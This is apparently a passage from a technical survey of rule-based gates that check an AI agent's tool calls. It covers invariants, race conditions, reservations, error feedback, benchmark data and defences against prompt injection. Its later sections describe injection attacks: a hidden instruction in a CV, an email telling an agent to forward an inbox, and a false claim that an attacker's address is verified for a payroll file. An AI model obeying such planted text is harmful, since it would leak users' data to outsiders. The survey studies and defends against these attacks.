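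The argument holds regardless of why the model chose an action, so it covers mistakes, injected instructions and action sequences that nobody thought to test. Hoare's rule for loops has the same form, and an agent behind a gate resembles a loop that repeatedly runs the next admissible action. *ToolGate* (2026) adapts this style of reasoning to single tool calls.

For the rule that refunds never exceed payments, the author has to go through every action type, including those that have nothing to do with refunds:

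| Action type | What it changes | Precondition that preserves the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | neither total | none |
| `take_payment` | raises paid | none |
| `issue_refund` | raises refunded | refunded + amount ≤ paid |
| `void_payment` | lowers paid | refunded ≤ paid − amount |

The case in the last row is easy to miss. If the customer made two payments of $50 and the shop has refunded $70, voiding one payment leaves $70 refunded against $50 paid. Even a careful precondition on refunds doesn't prevent this, because it isn't checked when a payment is voided.

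A program can check a small enough system by visiting every reachable state. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) does this for a model of a tool-using agent and reports that five invariants hold in all 273 states. The checker also found a counterexample in each of five deliberately broken models. For larger systems, a language model can write proofs for the proof checker Lean. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses this method for planning problems and guards against the language model changing the theorem to make it easier to prove.

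An invariant is stronger than the safety constraints in the 1998 PDDL manual, which a plan may violate temporarily as long as it satisfies them by the end. A plan that refunded $110 and then charged $10 back could satisfy such a constraint, but it would violate the invariant.

A true invariant can still permit actions that the people in charge would reject. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) gives an example in Lean in which two agents share a budget of 10. A supervisor approves a state in which the first agent has spent 2 and the second has spent nothing. The second agent then spends 6 on its own authority. The total of 8 is within budget, but the supervisor would not have approved it.

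### What the guarantee depends on

The proof concerns states and actions as the ontology describes them. It holds for the shop's actual money only if every route to a refund passes through the gate, the gate grounds each call correctly, the preconditions are strong enough, and the recorded facts are true and stay true until the tool runs. In the examples below, the shop uses a payment service without a cap on refunds, because Stripe's own cap would catch some of the failures.

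If a clerk refunds the last $30 in cash, the gate's record stays at $70. The agent can then refund another $30, and the customer has received $130 for a $100 order. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) excludes direct database writes, administrators' scripts and alternative tools from a similar guarantee unless they follow the same contracts. One of the five invariants in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* addresses this by requiring a capability token for every tool call, even after developers add parallel tools.

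Grounding fails if the gate and the tool use the same number for different things. Suppose order numbers restart each January. The gate checks this year's order 5512, which has $30 left to refund, while the tool pays out on last year's order 5512, which the shop has already refunded in full. Customers and agents can also mean different records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a lookup that returns an identifier only after the street name the user gives matches the record. It also notes that agents complete fewer tasks when gates stop actions on the wrong record.

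A precondition can seem cautious and still be too weak. If the contract required only that a refund not exceed the original payment, a $100 refund would pass after the first refund of $70, for a total of $170. An attempted proof would expose this, because the triple for `issue_refund` would fail. In a purchasing experiment in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), every purchase respected a per-call cap and a rate limit, but total exposure exceeded the tolerated level in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Adding a check on the total kept every run within that level.

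In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when conditions are missing from a contract. They tested sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, while other programs changed the same data. Dropping the condition on authorisation made 8.0% of decisions unsafe, and dropping the one that detects an already completed action made 4.0% unsafe. Dropping a condition on data integrity did no harm, because another condition happened to cover the same cases. They also tested five hazards that the full contracts did not mention, such as an approval that expires after the agent has read it, and the check on declared conditions missed all five in every trial.

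A recorded fact can be false because a message went missing. Suppose the payment service sends $30 but its reply never arrives. The gate treats the timeout as a failure, leaves the record at $70 and allows a second attempt. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message does not prove that nothing happened. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier reused on every retry so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. The caller can't provide this protection alone, because the receiver must keep a record of the keys.

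### Between the check and the payment

A fact can also be true when the gate reads it and false by the time the tool runs. Suppose two agents handle messages from customer 318 at the same time, and each requests a $20 refund on order 5512, which has $30 left to refund.

| Step | First refund | Second refund | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gate reads $70 refunded | | $70 |
| 2 | | gate reads $70 refunded | $70 |
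| 3 | 70 + 20 ≤ 100, so gate allows it | | $70 |
| 4 | | 70 + 20 ≤ 100, so gate allows it | $70 |
| 5 | tool pays $20 | | $90 |
| 6 | | tool pays $20 | $110 |

Each check was correct for the state it read, but the shop has refunded $110 on a $100 purchase. The induction proof doesn't cover this case because it requires the precondition to be true in the state where the action starts, and the second refund, for $20, starts when $90 has already been refunded.

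The record may not show the loss. If each process calculates 70 + 20 and stores the answer, the database will show only $90 refunded, and the gate would then allow another $10.

Conditions can change between a check and the action that relies on it, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and found that 56 could go wrong if something changed between two of the agent's calls. In one of the benchmark's environments, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls. Combining them into one tool cut this to 0.07 seconds, which leaves less time for a change but doesn't rule one out.

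*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents who each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget, so adding more checks of this kind does not help. In *Token Budgets* (2026), three child agents passed the same spending check but together spent 69 units against a cap of 60 in all 30 runs. A lock that let only one agent at a time check and reserve its spending prevented every overrun. *Global Coherence* offers two remedies, a common ledger or a fixed share for each agent. Fixed shares can't add up to more than the total, but they prevent one agent from using what another leaves unspent.

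For a shop whose refunds are entries in its own database, such as store credit, the simplest remedy is to check and write in one statement:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 20
WHERE  id = 5512  AND  refunded + 20 <= paid;
```

The database locks the order's row while it applies the first refund. It then tests the condition again for the second and changes nothing, because 90 + 20 exceeds 100. Since the statement changed no rows, the gate reports a refusal. If the refund involves several changes, such as a new entry in the accounts, the shop can put them in one transaction, a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail.

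Zheng and colleagues compared a check inside the write with a separate check followed by a write. When they forced a harmful change between the separate check and the write, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check. The check inside the write allowed no unsafe writes for the conditions in its contract, and took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. Under randomly timed traffic, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because it ran immediately before the write. An agent usually leaves a much longer gap between the two, and an attacker may be able to choose when the change happens.

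A gate can instead refuse a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This is simpler because the author doesn't have to list the relevant conditions, but it blocked 80% of the cases where the change was harmless or irrelevant. It also became unsafe when the model supplied the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and a wrong number sometimes matched the new version by chance.

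A check inside the write can still use outdated data. Zheng and colleagues tested a write that deletes a file only if no other record refers to it. When another program was adding such a reference at the same time, the database checked a snapshot taken before the reference existed and deleted the file in all 100 trials. The deletions stopped when both programs had to lock the file's row first. A shop that limits refunds per customer across several orders would need a similar lock on the customer's row.

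Peng gives a general condition under which the proof works again. Every concurrent run must have the same outcome as some sequence in which the system checks each action immediately before its effect. The invariant holds for every such sequence, so it also holds for the concurrent run. Peng's system, MasuGate, meets this condition by locking the facts that a rule reads and an action changes. In a test with 256 competing transfers and room for 50, a separate check let about 80 through, while MasuGate let through exactly 50. Transfers on unrelated budgets could still run in parallel. When each took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86 a second, compared with 53 under a single lock on everything.

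### Effects outside the database

A card refund happens at the payment company, which can't join a transaction in the shop's database. The shop could keep its data locked until the company replies, but a slow reply would block everyone else who needs that data. If the lock timed out first, the shop wouldn't know whether the refund had gone through.

The shop can reserve the money first. The invariant becomes refunded + reserved ≤ paid, and the refund has three steps:

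1. One transaction checks that 70 + 0 + 20 ≤ 100 and reserves $20.
2. The tool sends the refund to the payment company with an idempotency key.
3. A second transaction moves the $20 from reserved to refunded if the payment succeeded, or releases it if the payment definitely failed.

A second $20 request that arrives while the first $20 is reserved fails, since 70 + 20 + 20 exceeds 100. If the outcome of the first request is unclear, its $20 stays reserved until a person or program finds out what happened. This may temporarily block a legitimate refund, but it keeps the shop from overpaying. Peng outlines a similar method for outside services and leaves its design and testing to future work.

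Reservations also help when a person has to approve an action, which can put hours between the check and the action. In Peng's experiments, checking again after approval prevented all rule violations, but competing transfers had used up the budget by then, so every approved transfer failed. Reserving the money when the request went to the reviewer let all the approved transfers go through.

Some effects have no amount to reserve. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether the system can undo or delay them. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them if a later step fails, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until everything else has succeeded because nobody can unsend it. *Cordon* (2026) likewise offers true rollback only for local data it can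 restore. Once an effect has left the system, the system can only compensate for it with another action, which may also fail.

Permissions kept in another system cause the same problem. When Zheng and colleagues checked authorisation in one service and then wrote to a separate database, revocations that arrived between the check and the write went unnoticed, which made 9.1% of all trials unsafe. They suggest having the database verify the authorisation decision as part of the write.

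### Unknown facts

The ABox may contain nothing about a fact that a precondition mentions. Like SHACL, PDDL makes the closed-world assumption and treats the missing fact as false, unless the author declares an open world. This is safe for a condition such as "the customer is verified", because a missing record leads to a refusal. It is dangerous for "the account has no fraud warning", because the condition passes when nobody has run the fraud check.

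A rule's author can avoid this by rewriting the negative condition as a positive one, such as "a fraud check has finished and found nothing". *VEPA* (2026), which uses a language model to write rules for a gate, has an explicit value for "unknown" and instructs the model not to let that value satisfy a negative condition by accident. The same problem can occur with numbers. If a missing refund total defaults to zero, the gate will approve a full refund on an order that the shop has already refunded.

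When a fact is unknown, the gate can refuse the call, look the fact up or ask someone. A lookup is best if a reliable source exists and reading it changes nothing. SecureGARD's waiting verdict allows for a lookup. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, which denies a call when unsure but can name a read-only tool to run first. If only the customer knows the answer, such as whether they want a refund or an exchange, the agent has to ask. Refusal is the safe default in all other cases, though it causes some false refusals.

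A lookup can also return only part of the answer. An order might have twelve partial refunds, while the payment service returns the first ten and a note that more exist. A gate that adds up those ten will underestimate the total refunded. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* points out that Stripe's lists include such a note, but that the Model Context Protocol has no standard field for marking a tool's result as partial. The gate should treat a total as unknown until it has fetched every page of results.

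### Conditions on past actions

Some rules require events to happen in a certain order, such as an identity check before a refund. A precondition tests only the current state, but the author can record past events in that state. The action `verify_identity` adds the fact `verified`, and `issue_refund` requires it. The author must also decide what removes the fact, such as a change to the account's email address or the end of the conversation.

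A prohibition works in a similar way. To stop an agent from sending outside email after it has read the payroll, the ontology makes every action that reads the payroll add the fact `payroll_read`, and makes `send_email` require that fact to be absent. If an action that reads the payroll lacks this effect, an agent can use it and still send the email. Some gates accept rules about order directly and track these facts themselves.

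Checking a limit over time, such as at most two refunds in 30 days, requires the time of each refund and a trustworthy clock. MasuGate takes the current time from the system that holds the records rather than from the agent, which could escape the limit by giving a later date. It uses a fresh time when it rechecks a delayed request.

A gate can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. It can block a refund, but it can't make the agent send a confirmation after issuing one. At most, it can block a later step, such as closing the customer's case, until the agent has sent the confirmation. If the agent stops before then, the customer never receives it.

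### The cost of checking and planning

Checking one action takes little computation. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), as in SecureGARD, the check compares two sets of facts. The refund action has five conditions, so the gate needs only a few lookups and comparisons, however many other tools the agent has.

Planning a sequence is much harder because each choice leads to more choices. If 20 actions are possible at every step, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, sequences of ten actions. Fikes and Nilsson considered it impractical to try every applicable action, so STRIPS compared the current state with the goal and looked for actions that would reduce the difference. Such methods often help a great deal, but Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and no known method is fast on every problem.

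The check stays fast only if the conditions are simple. STRIPS allowed preconditions in full first-order logic, where a search for a proof may never end, and the program described in the 1970 note stops searching after a set amount of effort. MasuGate's rule language avoids the problem by excluding loops and arbitrary code.

Because the gate checks only the next action, it can let an agent reach a dead end. Suppose a passenger wants to move to a later flight. The passenger is entitled to cancel, so the agent cancels the old ticket, then finds that the later flight is full. Both the cancellation and the search met their preconditions. A planner with the seat records would have found the problem before the cancellation. If someone anticipates this case, the airline could require the agent to reserve a seat on the new flight before cancelling a ticket as part of a change.

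## Experiments on malformed requests

How much a gate helps depends on how often agents send faulty requests and whether they can correct them after a refusal. In experiments from 2026, the strongest models sent few malformed requests and could usually repair them. They made well-formed calls at the wrong time much more often than they made malformed ones.

### How often agents make malformed calls

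Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEscapeBench*, tested agents on puzzles modelled on escape rooms. The tools are unfamiliar and many need a result from another tool, so the agent has to work out the right order from clues. The researchers counted calls that left out a required argument, calls to an object that wasn't a tool, and calls in the wrong format. On puzzles with 20 linked tools and objects, the average counts per puzzle were:

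| Model | Tool calls | Missing argument | Not a tool | Wrong format | Errors per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 213.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 137.6 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 151.2 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 | 120.4 | 10.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 11.3 |

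The last column shows the total of the three errors divided by the number of calls. The first three models, which also solved the most puzzles, made about one such error in every 200 calls. GPT-5 made one in every nine calls, and the later GPT-5.4 made almost none.

The same agents often called a tool before they had the results it needed. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 17.1% of its calls to tools that depend on earlier steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 22.1%. Only about half of the two models' calls to such tools used values from the right earlier outputs.

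Studies that break the errors down further mostly use older or smaller models. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) found that 54.5% of the argument errors by OpenAI's o1-mini were incorrect arguments, 28.5% were missing ones and 17.0% were extra ones. When the model chose tools wrongly, it usually left out one that the task required (61.7%) or invented one (35.5%). *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) counted wrong types separately and found that every model made this error less often than it used wrong tool names, missed information or made redundant calls. A gate can catch invented tools, missing arguments and wrong types, but it can't catch an agent's failure to make a call.

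*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a benchmark in which users left out information that a tool required. The models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. The resulting call passes the schema check even though the value is wrong.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested the effect of replacing one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. In the 376 runs where the agent made at least one call and every call passed validation, the share of wrong final results rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Across the whole experiment, the replacement turned 286 correct results into wrong ones, and in 157 of those cases the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

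A developer with access to a model's internals can also look for these errors with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's call was wrong. For most of the models they analysed, a probe rated a random wrong call as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one more than 80% of the time. That is good enough to flag calls for a closer look, but a gate that refused every flagged call would also refuse some correct ones.

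### Syntax errors and failed preconditions

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) measured syntax errors and failed preconditions on the same tasks. The language models read each task in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL model checked every action. In one set of tasks, which involved assigning web traffic to servers, a plan could name a real server and a real batch of traffic but still fail because the server was full.

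In the first part of the study, four models wrote complete plans under six prompting methods. A plan counted as malformed if the software couldn't parse it, or if it named an object that didn't exist or had the wrong type. On the 40 solvable tasks, 1.3% of the plans were malformed, while 46% to 64%, depending on the prompting method, contained an action whose precondition failed.

One of the methods, Self-Refine, prompted the model to find and correct unknown names, wrong numbers of arguments and formatting mistakes in its own plan. Few plans were malformed, so Self-Refine had little to fix. It never raised a model's success rate by more than five percentage points over a single direct prompt.

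In the second part, agents acted one step at a time. A malformed call returned an error and changed nothing, so the agent could try again. An action with a failed precondition ended the run because the researchers treated it as a safety violation. These violations ended 66% to 68% of the runs on solvable tasks. The instructions advised checking the current state when unsure, but agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The best agent solved 40.0% of the solvable tasks, compared with 77.5% for the best complete plans.

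The rules of the second part exaggerate the practical difference between the two kinds of error. A gate that checked preconditions would refuse each violating call, and the agent could then continue. The researchers leave open whether their agents would have recovered. The models were also older and do not reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer models probably violate fewer preconditions. But AgentEscapeBench found that stronger models also made far more premature calls than malformed ones.

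### Tools compiled from an ontology

Zhou and colleagues built a system that generates its checks from an ontology. The system reads papers about metal-organic polyhedra, cage-shaped molecules with metal and organic parts, and records how chemists made them. It stores these records in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

The system first gives a language model the TBox of the chemistry ontology and some general instructions. The model uses these to write Python functions that create database entries, and the system offers the functions to an agent as tools. The agent can't write to the database in any other way, so every new entry has to pass the functions' checks.

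The generated code enforces the ontology's formal axioms, which determine which classes a relation may connect, what kind of data a field may hold and how many values it may have. Unlike an OWL reasoner, the code uses a range axiom to reject a value of the wrong class. The ontology's written comments become guidance in the tool descriptions and prompts, such as what counts as a separate synthesis step and when to reuse an existing entry. The agent can misread this guidance, and no code enforces it.

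The function `create_temperature` shows how a hard check works. It looks up the unit in the ontology, checks the number, and only then creates an entry for the temperature. In an example that Zhou and colleagues give, a paper states that chemists heated a mixture at 120 C for 12 hours. The agent copies the unit and calls the temperature tool with the value 120 and the unit "C". The ontology doesn't allow that abbreviation, so the tool creates nothing and returns an error with these fields:

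```
{"ok": false,
 "error_type": "OntologyConstraintViolation",
 "field": "unit",
 "allowed_values": ["degree Celsius", "kelvin"]}
```

The agent matches "C" to "degree Celsius" and resends the call with only the unit changed. This time the tool creates the entry and returns its identifier. If the agent had also misread 120 as 210, the second call would still have succeeded, because both are valid temperatures.

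The researchers tested the system on 30 papers, from which people had extracted 6,705 items by hand. They retrieved the system's records with fixed database queries and compared them with the human ones, so a fact that the agent had found but linked to the wrong entry counted as missing.

Precision, the share of the system's items that were correct, was 0.844. Recall, the share of the human items that the system found, was 0.808. The F1 score combines the two:

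F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.826

To test the effect of feedback, the researchers disabled the code that returned validation messages to the agent:

| Type of information | Items | F1 with feedback | F1 without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis steps | 4,940 | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Characterisation data | 926 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Reaction chemicals | 675 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
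| Chemical building units | 164 | 0.771 | 0.768 |

The score for synthesis steps fell by 0.271, mainly because the agent created fewer complete steps. It also numbered steps inconsistently, split them unnecessarily and left more placeholder values. The other scores hardly changed. The checks probably have more to correct in a synthesis step because it has an order, several parameters and links to chemicals.

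This test doesn't isolate the effect of explaining errors, because disabling the feedback also removed the checks for required fields, units and step order. The lower score could come from losing the refusals, the explanations or both. A fairer comparison would keep the checks and replace each message with "invalid call".

Every reaction chemical that the system recorded was correct, but it missed 282 of the 675 that people had found. Checking calls allows a tool to reject a bad entry, but it can't catch a chemical that the agent overlooked, because there is no call to check.

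Zhou and colleagues tested only one scientific domain. They also never changed the ontology and reran the process, although easier updating is one of the main reasons to generate tools from an ontology. The experiment measures data quality, where someone can later correct an error such as a wrong unit in a record. It does not measure the harm from actions such as sending a customer a wrong refund.

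### Which error messages help

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, changed the wording of an error while keeping everything else the same. They took tasks from an established tool-use benchmark and replaced one correct call in each with a call that failed. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, then read one of six error messages and continued the task. Recovery meant that every service was in the correct state at the end of the turn. The average recovery rates for three of the messages were:

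| Reason for the failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Identifier that does not exist | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% |

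When the fault was in the call, the wording of the error message made almost no difference. Even when the message gave the wrong next step, the recovery rate stayed within four percentage points of the rate for "Operation failed." The agent could check the call and find, for instance, that it contained "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number. But Xu and Wu planted these mistakes, and a model may be worse at detecting its own.

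The wording of the error message mattered much more when the cause lay outside the call. An agent can't tell from its own request that a session has expired or that it lacks a permission. Naming the login tool in the message raised the recovery rate for missing permissions from 0% to 53%. After a rate limit, agents usually gave up if the message only told them to wait, but most succeeded if it also named the call to repeat.

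Advice that the agents could not follow reduced recovery most in the newest large model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra recovered in 75% of runs when an expired-login message gave only the cause, but in only 6% when the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agents had no way to do. The login tool was still available, but Astra often left the user to fix the problem. GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell less, from 76% to 58%. A gate should therefore suggest only steps that the agent can carry out with its own tools.

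An agent may also not know a service's business rules. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) tested recipe rules that a model couldn't easily guess, such as a requirement for one particular brand of gluten-free flour. The service returned a generic error, a plain-English diagnosis, or the diagnosis plus the values to send next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 16.7%, 46.7% and 86.7% of the attempts, respectively. GPT-4o mini also did better with a diagnosis than with a generic error, but its further improvement when given the exact values, from 50.0% to 63.3%, could have been due to chance.

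Canedo and Chethan repeated the test on a fictional refund service with amount limits and approval rules. Together, three models completed 45.6% of attempts after a generic error, 47.8% after a diagnosis and 100% after suggested values. The same team wrote the rules and the suggestions, and the suggestions came close to giving the answer, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks.

Some kinds of malformed request are harder for models to repair. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) studied agents that write queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. The agents recovered from 88% of 75 schema violations, but from none of 31 pure syntax errors and only one of 13 type mismatches. The samples are small, and a database query has a more complicated grammar than a typical tool call. Still, the results suggest that constrained decoding, which prevents syntax errors,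 can be worth having even when an agent can retry.

Where an error appears can also affect how a model responds. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished errors that a model should handle by repeating the same call, correcting the call, or sending the user a message. After a temporary error that appeared only in the tool's output, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

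The researchers then added a new user turn that repeated the error and gave the appropriate next action. On the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on a second benchmark, so developers need to test the placement with their own model and tasks.

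### Calls to unavailable tools

Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, describe a gate that rejects calls to tools that are unavailable on the current turn. To shorten the prompt, their system gives the model a brief summary of every tool but loads full schemas for only about ten. It chooses these tools by matching them to the user's message and checking that the current state meets their preconditions. If the model calls any other tool, the gate returns an error with a list of the available ones.

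The paper states that the gate fired on 2.3% of turns. In 78% of those cases, the model chose an available tool on its next turn, and in the other 22% it asked the user for clarification.

These percentages are not reliable evidence about agents. The paper's evaluation is a simulation that builds prompts and counts their tokens, and Sadani and Kumar state that they claim no measurements from live agent runs. Such a simulation can't show how often a model calls an unavailable tool or what it does after a refusal. The paper doesn't explain where the figures came from.

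The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the outcome. One passage states that the gate never caused an unrecoverable failure, but the analysis of failed tasks lists three in which the gate blocked a call and the model didn't recover. Even accurate figures would be hard to compare with rates of invented tool names, because this gate also blocks calls to real tools whose schemas the system did not load.

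### How long to keep retrying

*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since easy tasks make both recovery and completion more likely. The low rate after partial recovery suggests that one uncorrected error is often enough to make an agent fail the task.

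*PruneTIR* (2026) found that a model that hasn't fixed a faulty call within a few turns tends to keep failing, sometimes until it runs out of turns. As failed calls accumulate in the conversation, the model also stops checking its own work.

*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) tries to avoid both problems for small models. Its "Schema Gate" rejects an invalid call before it runs and sends a list of the faults to a separate repair step, which keeps the error messages out of the main conversation. The gate then checks the repaired call. Each run has a fixed limit on repairs.

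However, when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and its result from the conversation, Llama models had serious trouble stopping after errors they couldn't fix. Keeping the failed call and adding the note in a new user turn avoided this. A gate can also count its refusals and pass the task to a person after the second or third, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model.

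## Experiments on injected instructions

A gate can identify and refuse a malformed call by checking the call alone. But an attacker who manipulates an agent wants the resulting call to work, so the call will usually name a real tool and give it valid arguments. Experiments on such attacks therefore test whether a gate can refuse a well-formed call.

### Why a well-formed call can serve an attacker

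Indirect prompt injection lets someone with no access to an agent influence it through text the agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction.

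Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether the user or a stranger wrote it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds the user's privileges and an outsider can trick it into using them. Since training may never fully remove this weakness, David C advises developers to limit the system's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. A gate that applies fixed rules is one such safeguard.

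*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks it to carry out the tasks listed in an email, which are to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to a chat service. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent calls `send_email` with that address as the recipient and the inbox as the body. The tool exists, both arguments have the right type, and the user is allowed to send email. The agent then posts the summary as requested, so the user may not notice the theft.

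An attacker can also change the arguments of a call the user wanted. In an example from *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, and an attacker injects an instruction to book one from London to New York. A list of permitted tools doesn't prevent this, because the task needs the booking tool.

### How SecureGARD handles a false claim

Xiong and colleagues designed SecureGARD to stop calls like these. In their payroll example, outlined earlier, a user asks an agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. An injected email gives the attacker's address and says it is already verified. The agent then proposes to send the file there.

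Grounding turns this call into an action *x* of type `SendEmailAction` and records that the address came from an email. The TBox rules for this task, which use the four relations described earlier, might be:

```
SendEmailAction   requires     VerifiedRecipient
LookUpContact     observes     VerifiedRecipient
ConfirmAddress    establishes  VerifiedRecipient
EditContact       invalidates  VerifiedRecipient
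```

The first two rules come from the payroll example, and the other two are hypothetical. An action that *observes* a state can reveal whether that state holds, but looking up an address doesn't make it correct.

The user did ask the agent to send this file to Dora, so the gate doesn't forbid the call outright. It then computes the missing requirements:

*M* = Req(*x*) \ State(*A*) = {`VerifiedRecipient` for Dora at this address}

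The email's claim has no effect on *M* because free text can't add a fact to the ABox. The verdict is therefore *waiting*.

SecureGARD keeps the waiting call and its missing requirement in a separate record called TaskState, which tracks the agent's progress but can't authorise anything. The *observes* rule identifies a contact lookup as a way to obtain the evidence. The agent proposes the lookup, which must pass the same checks as any other call. When the lookup succeeds, the gate adds Dora's real address to the ABox, because the tool's structured output verifies it. SecureGARD then rechecks the original call, finds that the recipient conflicts with this fact, and returns *forbidden*.

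The method depends on the contact list being correct. If an attacker had already persuaded an agent to save the false address under Dora's name, the lookup would confirm it. SecureGARD's rule that every change must follow from the user's goal should block that earlier edit, if the gate was in use at the time. The gate would also refuse a legitimate message if Dora had really moved to a new address and announced it by email, but no one had updated the contact list.

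### The three benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. Pairing these tasks with 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outsider, gives 629 attack cases. Ordinary code inspects the final state to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injected instruction might fool the judge too.

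AgentDojo has three measures that later studies also use. Ordinary success is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Success under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, cover ten settings, including finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools. They let the attacker add tools to the agent's toolkit as well as text to what it reads. An attack succeeds if

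Agent(*q*, *O* ⊕ *x*ₑ, *T* + *T*ₑ) = *a*ₘ,

where *q* is the user's request, *O* is the output of earlier tools, *x*ₑ is the injected text and ⊕ joins the two. *T* is the normal set of tools, *T*ₑ contains the attacker's tools, and *a*ₘ is the malicious action. A gate with a fixed list of approved tools could stop such an attack without an ontology, as long as nobody had put the attacker's tools on the list. Xiong and colleagues used only ASB's prompt-injection tests, and left out attacks on an agent's memory, for example.

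*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes some defences look more practical than they are. An agent can plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks completely before it reads anything, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDyn's 60 tasks all require the agent to change its plan along the way, and they take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence that ignores every instruction in outside text will fail these tasks. AgentDyn also has 560 attack cases, in which the injected text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

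### Results against other defences

Xiong and colleagues compared SecureGARD with an undefended agent and four other defences:

- Tool Filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted material, and makes the rest unavailable.
- Progent checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments, which a language model writes for the task and updates as the agent works.
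- DRIFT plans the expected calls in advance, judges any departures from the plan, and masks instructions in tool outputs that conflict with the user's request.
- CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model extracts values from untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record at every tool call.

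The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first number in each cell is for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and the second is for the newer Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Defence | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 / 2.8 | 49.1 / 10.5 | 50.0 / 2.2 |
| Tool Filter | 9.0 / 0.8 | no result | 6.2 / 0.0 |
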